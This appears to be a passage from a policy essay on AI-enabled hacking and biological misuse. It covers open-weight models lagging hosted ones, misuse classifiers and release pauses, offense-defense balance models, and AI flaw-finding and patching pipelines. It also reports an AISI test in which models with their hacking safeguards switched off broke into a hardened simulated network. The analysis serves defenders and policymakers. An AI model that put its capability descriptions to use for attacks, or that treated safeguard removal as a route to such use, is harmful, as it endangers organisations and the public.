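Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because breaking software takes much the same skills as writing it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the best example so far. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, having removed hacking-related data from its training but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0 percent on a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as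 often, though it still outscored its predecessor.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This standard is weak because any open model that trails the best hosted ones can meet it, even if it is far better at hacking than everything else people can use without safeguards.

### How much time hosted safeguards buy

Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best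 American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures of overall ability in 2026 gave slightly longer gaps. In May, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models. Raschka's method puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at its launch in July, but in *On Kimi K3* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months, because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on tests.

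Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a longer gap in cybersecurity, six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that its results didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jump that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April, and didn't cover other subjects such as biology.

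Suppose a well-protected hosted model becomes able to do some dangerous task on January 1, and an open model can do the same task six and a half months later. Improving the hosted safeguards from 99 to 99.99 percent reliability lowers the risk until mid-July. After that, an attacker can use the open model, and the improvement makes hardly any difference for this task. Hosted safeguards therefore delay misuse, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it.

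Open models that trail the frontier can already do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries that nobody could limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

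The least-protected-model argument doesn't justify taking down American companies' classifiers, though some people conclude that the companies might as well do so. thezvi also rejects that conclusion. An attacker who already has last spring's abilities would still gain from this autumn's, which only hosted models have. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

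Hardware slows the spread a little more. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used, according to Tom's Hardware. Most people who want to use the largest open models have to rent access, and the companies that provide it can add their own classifiers and account checks. Attackers can avoid these safeguards if they find a company that hasn't added them.

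### Anthropic's release pause

In an essay on November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* shows was a separate decision.

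The classifiers had very good results in January but were not good enough by November. The published tests used older models such as Claude Opus 4, and the eight questions didn't cover hacking. More capable models also need better safeguards. If a new model's help makes an attack ten times as likely to succeed, its safeguards have to fail a tenth as often to keep the danger the same.

Such a pause helps most when the company is ahead of its rivals. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models on the index that Raschka used, so a much stronger successor might have no public equal for a while. Holding it back would then deny attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The same pause by a company in tenth place would achieve little. Even for the leader, the benefit lasts only until a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

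A pause by Anthropic has a mixed effect on the open-weight gap. Open developers can keep going during the pause, so the time between Anthropic's next public model and an open equivalent may shrink. Defenders would then lose part of their head start, unless Anthropic gave some of them early access, which a pause on *general* release allows. But rivals can't learn from a model that isn't public. thezvi thought that Kimi K3 got part of its ability through distillation from Claude, meaning that it was trained on Claude's answers.

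### The case for and against open weights

AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also lists benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A business can build on the model without fearing that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Moonshot adds that open models let more organizations inspect and repair their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

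Open weights are also the surest way to provide the open access that spreads power in the Corrigible Contender story. When weights are open, no company can decide who counts as a trusted user or what everyone else may ask.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can withdraw it the same day or add a new classifier, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A developer that waits too long can still publish the weights later, which is a good reason to wait when in doubt. But waiting also does harm, some of which may last, because neglected software stays unrepaired and the leading companies get more time to entrench themselves.

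The balance probably differs by subject. In software, defenders need much the same skills as attackers, so removing those skills from open models hurts both. In biology, few people outside specialist laboratories need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could lose much of this kind of knowledge without getting worse at unrelated tasks. Releasing a model openly therefore looks much easier to justify if risky biology has been strictly filtered out than if nothing has.

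Developers can also leave time for testing before releasing a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers examined it in between, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models for hacking. Eleven days is a short time to find out what a model can do, and a longer hosted period would harm the developer much less than a release it came to regret. Open developers can also learn from the hosted models that reached the same level of ability months earlier, though if those models caused no disaster, good safeguards may have been the reason.

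## When defense can beat attack

Safeguards on hosted models limit misuse for a few months, until open-weight models offer much the same abilities to almost anyone. After that, the safety of a world with many AI systems depends largely on how much an attack costs compared with the defenses it has to overcome.

### Measuring the balance

The offense–defense balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. In war, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat $1 million worth of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

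The ratio varies by field. A software company can write one fix and send it to a billion devices, but there is no comparable way to update a billion people's immune systems. The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants, since stealing one file may take much less work than shutting down a whole network.

Even within one field, the balance between attack and defense can change with the amount both sides spend. A wall along half a border does little good, because an army can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens in general when attackers and defenders both invest more.

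### Finding every flaw

Their model of software starts with a program that has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, which on average number

A(N − D)/N.

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws, counting the effort of finding one flaw as one unit.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who searches equally hard | Effort an attacker needs for one usable flaw | Attacker's effort divided by defender's |
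|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1.01 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. In a system with 100 flaws, AI tools that made both sides five times better at searching would help the attacker if the defender had been finding 10, but would help the defender if it had been finding 20 and could now find them all.

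Garfinkel and Dafoe gave four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully protecting a point must stop an attack there. Second, a defender who spends enough must be able to fully protect every point. Third, lower spending must leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and do real damage if it succeeds at any point.

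Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because too many interceptors would get in one another's way. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Nine percent of the missiles get past both, so 9 out of 100 get through, and 90 out of 1,000 if both sides fire ten times as many.

The software model is optimistic in assuming that the program stays fixed. Real developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and AI helps them write more. Defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. But attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which favors the defender.

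The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to fix the program and get everyone to install the fix. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a LessWrong post, predicts that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favor defense, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because fixes reach users slowly.

### Defensive acceleration

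Defensive acceleration is an attempt to shift the balance toward defense. Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay covered physical, biological, cyber and information defense. Buterin (2025) gave more examples in *d/acc*, including filtered indoor air, open-source vaccines, software mathematically proven to work as intended, and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

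Buterin wants these defenses to be decentralized for two reasons. Where attacking is easy, people may live in constant danger or accept a protector who never gives up power. A central authority can also be dangerous itself. He points to government-funded virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and to the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He therefore favors tools that protect people whether or not those in charge are good.

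The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may not be time to build all these defenses unless someone also slows down the dangerous technology. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

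In 2025 he suggested two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability for people who use AI and companies that provide it, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment an AI hacks, who would then have a reason to secure it. The second, if liability isn't enough, is to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all approve their use every week. The world could then cut its computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He considered both measures temporary, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

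The pause fits awkwardly with decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin's design limits favoritism, though, since the bodies would have to approve all chips or none. He clearly doesn't expect protective technology to be enough if superintelligence comes soon.

### A vulnerable world

Some weapons may also have no affordable defense. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city no matter what, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Threats of punishment wouldn't stop them, and nobody could remove all the world's glass and metal.

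According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or global governance. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

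The danger depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Like Buterin, he wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones, but he adds that this can't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once both kinds of technology have matured. The remaining option against such weapons is very close surveillance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, at a cost of about $140 per person a year. Buterin quotes this scenario as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid. The two men disagree more about whether defenders can count on having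 a better option than about which outcome is attractive.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. This is a fair objection to claims about a trend, but it is weaker against the possibility of one sudden discovery, which past data might not predict.

Attackers seem most likely to have a lasting advantage in biology. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker needs only one release, while defenders have to protect billions of people. Even an excellent vaccine takes time to develop, manufacture and deliver. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their models don't show whether heavier spending would eventually favor defense against them.

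Defenders don't have to prevent every infection, however. An outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose each case would normally cause three. Filtered air might cut that to 1.5, and precautions that make 60 percent of people 60 percent less likely to pass on the disease would lower it to

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96.

These measures could work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. But if each case would normally cause six others, the measures would only reduce that number to 1.92, and the outbreak would keep growing. An attacker who could choose among diseases would have a reason to choose one that spreads this easily.

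### Finishing before attackers catch up

Even where a good defense exists, defenders have to put it in place in time. If they get a new AI capability first, their lead is long enough only if

time to find + time to fix + time to deploy < lead.

Suppose defenders have a six-month lead. They spend one month finding the flaws in a widely used program and another month fixing them. Users then install the patch at a steady rate, over one, four or twelve months.

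| Time to deploy | Everyone protected after | Systems protected when attackers catch up | Chance of finishing first if times are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 100% | 67% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 100% | 50% |
| 12 months | 14 months | 33% | 30% |

With the slowest deployment, two thirds of systems are still exposed when attackers catch up, and some stay exposed for another eight months. Finding and fixing the flaws instantly would raise the protected share from 33 to 50 percent. Halving the deployment time would raise it to 67 percent.

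The last column uses a model from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Here the six months and the defenders' total times are only averages, and each side is as likely to finish in one month as in any other if it hasn't finished already. If the developer keeps the capability private, the chance that defenders finish first is

average lead / (average lead + defenders' average time).

Attackers may catch up early, so even defenders who need only three months on average fail one time in three. In Commey's more extreme example, attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years. Defenders then finish first only one time in nine, however long the developer waits.

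Defenders' real leads may be even shorter than they look. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the open-weight Kimi K3 to discover new vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers can also work backward from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox, so releasing a patch can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

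Many organizations are slow to update their software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such companies have often escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and has a 5 percent chance of bringing in $100,000. The expected return is $5,000, so the attack isn't worth trying. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defenses are no worse than before.

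### What recent models suggest

Giving attackers and defenders the same AI may not help defenders much. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which defenders must find a flaw, then build, test and distribute a repair, while attackers only need to find the flaw and build an attack. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders' overall losses barely changed.

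Giving defenders a head start helped much more. When only defenders had Mythos Preview for the first 24 weeks, while attackers still used the previous model, the frequency fell back to 0.27. Twenty-four weeks is slightly less than the recent open-weight gap in cybersecurity, so a head start of this length looks feasible, but only barely.

These results are rough. Landolt and colleagues asked AI systems playing five kinds of expert to estimate how quickly each model could complete each step. They also assumed that all users install a repair within 63 days, an average for the software industry. Murphy and Stone's slowest companies would take longer.

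Speeding up one step of defense may not be enough if another is still too slow. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models defense as discovering flaws and patching them. For defenders to keep up, attackers' activity must grow more slowly than defenders can do either. In one example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the limit and successful attacks grow without bound. Defenders with a fixed budget do best by balancing discovery and patching.

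Keeping a model private doesn't always give defenders the advantage, either. Commey points out that states and well-funded criminals may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital or a volunteer programmer can. He compared four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Early access for defenders was best in 31 percent of them, and immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they shifted a lot when he changed the range of assumptions. Still, they suggest that developers should consider whom a delay would hold back.

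### Adapting before a capability spreads

Defenders can also prepare in ways that don't depend on having the best AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They argue that controlling AI systems directly becomes less practical as more developers become able to build such systems. Training a model like GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

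Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, defense or remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into revealing secret designs. The company could avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training the employees and letting very few of them open the designs. As a remedy, it could keep false designs among the real ones so that a successful theft would do less harm.

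In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads widely. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and could prepare by training power grid operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling masks.

Toner thinks trying to stop the spread forever would be ineffective and bad for freedom. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling, so governments would have to watch ever smaller companies and eventually individuals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

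She does support short delays in releasing new capabilities and better forecasts that let people start preparing sooner. In the example above, either delaying release by two months or starting preparation two months earlier would raise the slowest group's protected share from 33 to 50 percent. A forecast can prompt a company to replace old software or hire people to install updates, though it can't reveal flaws that only a future model could find.

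Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### Evidence of a defensive advantage

Experts disagree about whether defense can beat attack in cybersecurity. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that defenders may not keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automation. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the outcome varies from tool to tool and depends partly on decisions about research and deployment.

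Contests between AI agents provide some direct evidence. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked one another's systems while keeping their own running. The difference between their success at breaking in and at defending was not statistically significant. This counts against a large, inevitable advantage for attackers, but it doesn't establish that the two sides were equal. The contests also didn't reproduce the delays at real companies, some of which take a year to install a patch.

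Better evidence would be that attackers had to spend more to attack ordinary organizations successfully, even as their tools improved. Researchers could also check whether defenders are close to finding every flaw by comparing what two teams find. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program and another finds 50, including 30 of the same ones. The first team has found 60 percent of the second team's flaws. If the teams worked independently, the first team has probably found about 60 percent of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. An overlap near 100 percent would suggest that few flaws were left to find. The teams would need different AI models, since two copies of one model might overlook the same flaws.

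Biology is harder to judge because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. If the chance of such an attack were 5 percent each year, ten years would still pass without one about 60 percent of the time. Instead of counting attacks, researchers could measure how quickly health agencies detect natural outbreaks, how soon vaccines reach most people, and how much filtered air reduces infections. They would also have to test the defenses against diseases that spread faster than natural ones, because an attacker would look for the diseases that the defenses handle worst.

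## Defensive uses of AI in software and biology

Defenders' slowest steps largely determine whether they finish before attackers catch up. AI has made it much easier to find software flaws, but has so far done less to speed up fixing them and installing the fixes. In biology, a laboratory can design a vaccine in days, but testing it and making enough doses takes months.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

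After someone finds a flaw in a program, someone else usually has to confirm that it is real and that an attacker could reach it. The program's maintainers, often volunteers, then write and test a patch. Finders normally keep the details private until users can install the patch.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could handle the first few steps alone. The teams built fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs, according to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner.

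For the final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 such flaws in Java programs, but none of the six they found in C, the language of most operating systems.

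These results were impressive for 2025, but a patch could earn points in the contest without a maintainer accepting it or a user installing it.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their software for flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organizations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

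Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the number of findings at each stage on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Human review is the first bottleneck. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, but they had done this for only one possible flaw in six. Maintainers received 1,862 reviewed reports and 3,225 unreviewed ones. In some cases, they received unreviewed reports because they had asked for everything.

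Patching is an even tighter bottleneck. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed in May that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. Over the next 164 days, reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and patched flaws by about three, so the backlog rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

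The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged a problem, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that presumably excludes flaws still unpatched. Companies fixing their own code were much faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. They patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an Anthropic product that ran on a weaker model.

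Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports a less favorable count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, and among its 7,349 entries Garrity found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixed flaws. In September, VulnCheck had found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard listed 421. Since then the ledger's total has risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208, so the ledger may be out of date. Both totals are small compared with the number of flaws reported.

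A confirmed flaw isn't always worth fixing. The dashboard's 94 percent confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

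In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. This relieves the shortage of reviewers by giving more work to maintainers, who are even scarcer, so the scanner will help projects whose maintainers have time to use it.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Codex Security searches a customer's code, tests whether an attacker could reach each flaw, and proposes a patch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that between March and June the tool scanned 30,000 codebases and automatically classified more than 500,000 findings as fixed. Glasswing's figure of 629 counts patches that open-source maintainers have released, so the two numbers aren't comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities* gives a narrower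 figure for Codex Security, which had helped fix over 3,000 critical flaws by April.

Google's CodeMender also writes patches, and open-source projects accepted 72 of them during its research phase, according to Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026). Google's security firm Mandiant has a separate tool in which several AI agents challenge one another's findings. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that this tool found more than 100 serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code. A consultant still reproduces every attack before Mandiant counts the flaw.

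Fixing some flaws takes far more coordination than issuing a single patch. In 2026 the research firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers, researchers and security companies to fix this and a related flaw, and to prepare protections before anyone published the details. During that time another company, Wiz, independently found both flaws.

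### What a large search misses

When a defender searches hard for vulnerabilities, the number left for attackers to find depends on how much their searches overlap. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 gives some idea of this overlap.

Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects together. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could search any part of the code. A separate agent decided which findings were real and new. For comparison, other agents running on the same model worked independently, each in a part of the code Anthropic assigned.

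| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws the other search missed | 254 | 9 |

Both searches found 12 of the same flaws. The larger search used about four times as many tokens and found nearly 13 times as many flaws, but it missed 9 of the 21 (43 percent) that the smaller search found.

If a defender had run the larger search and fixed all 266 flaws, an attacker who then ran the smaller one would find nine usable flaws instead of 21. The attacker would use about 720,000 tokens per usable flaw, up from 310,000, which is an improvement but still leaves the defender far from safe. Running both searches would raise the defender's total only from 266 to 275, but the nine extra flaws are the ones this attacker would have found. Defenders should therefore vary their methods, and probably their models,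 instead of only making one search larger.

The search areas differed, which complicates the comparison. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. The larger search found roughly 133 flaws there, including 12 of the other search's 21, so if the searches were independent, the core code would contain about

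133 × 21/12 ≈ 233 flaws.

The two searches together found about 142 of these, which would leave around 90 for someone else to find. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 21 flaws, and the share that the larger search missed could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 66 percent. Both searches also used the same model, and an attacker using a different one might find even fewer of the flaws that the defender found.

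Different researchers find the same flaw independently often enough to matter. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have repeatedly seen a second researcher find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Wiz's discovery of the PHP flaws is another example. An attacker can also find the same flaw, so a flaw on a maintainer's waiting list isn't safely hidden.

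### Publishing and installing fixes

AI has greatly increased the number of patches organizations have to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 update, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Across the industry, newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

Attackers exploit very few published software flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports data from Google's threat researchers in which attackers had exploited one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. An organization that can't keep up should therefore start with the flaws already under attack, but this means a flaw gets priority only after someone has become a victim.

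Once a flaw is public, attackers can exploit it quickly. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within a week. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google has since found an operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involvement.

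Installing a fix can be slow even for people who are trying. In November, news of a flaw in Java leaked before the planned date, and the developers released fixes the same afternoon. But many products contain their own copy of Java, and as Hackaday points out, the usual tools for finding vulnerable components would miss this flaw. Each organization had to find and replace every copy.

One way to save time is to shorten testing. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them. Installing early makes sense for a server exposed to attack from the internet, but less sense for a hospital machine that a bad patch could stop.

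### The test on a hardened network

A December 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the attack capabilities defenders face. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models successfully attacked a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

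The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would still be alarming at that price.

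The conditions favored the attackers in several ways, most of which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords.
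- One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. It also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

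The experiment's lack of a security team probably matters most. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders that long to notice it and disconnect the affected machines, and AI could monitor for such activity around the clock. A fair test of defensive AI would repeat the experiment with AI systems guarding the network. It would also include the ordinary daily activity that can trigger false alarms, because operators would soon stop using a system that mistakenly shut down the network every week.

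Most real attackers don't yet need such skill. The NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they exploited known weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. Installing existing patches would presumably have stopped many of them, and the NCSC now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

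### Software with proofs

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which searching for flaws never does. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took another 11, not counting the tools the team built for it. At that rate, about 800 lines per person-year, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take around 50,000 person-years.

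The approach has held up against skilled attackers. In a later DARPA project, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4. Professional hackers who were given control of one part of its computer couldn't reach the parts that flew the aircraft. The engineers didn't have to verify all the helicopter's software, because the kernel kept the unverified parts separate.

AI could greatly lower the cost of verification, since AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. AI can also rewrite the proof whenever the code changes, a chore that has discouraged many companies from using verification. The 2009 figures are therefore a poor guide to what verification should cost now. Large programs still need specifications, however, and few have them.

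People still have to make sure the specification describes what they want. A payment program could provably follow a specification that doesn't forbid negative payments. Proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware and other software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, caused by false assumptions about the parts outside the proof. So verification is most useful for small, stable components that everything else depends on, such as kernels and cryptography. For most other software, finding and patching flaws will remain necessary for years.

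### Screening DNA orders

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with sequences from known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can stop someone who lacks the skill or equipment to make the DNA themselves, but it does nothing about natural outbreaks or people who already have a dangerous organism.

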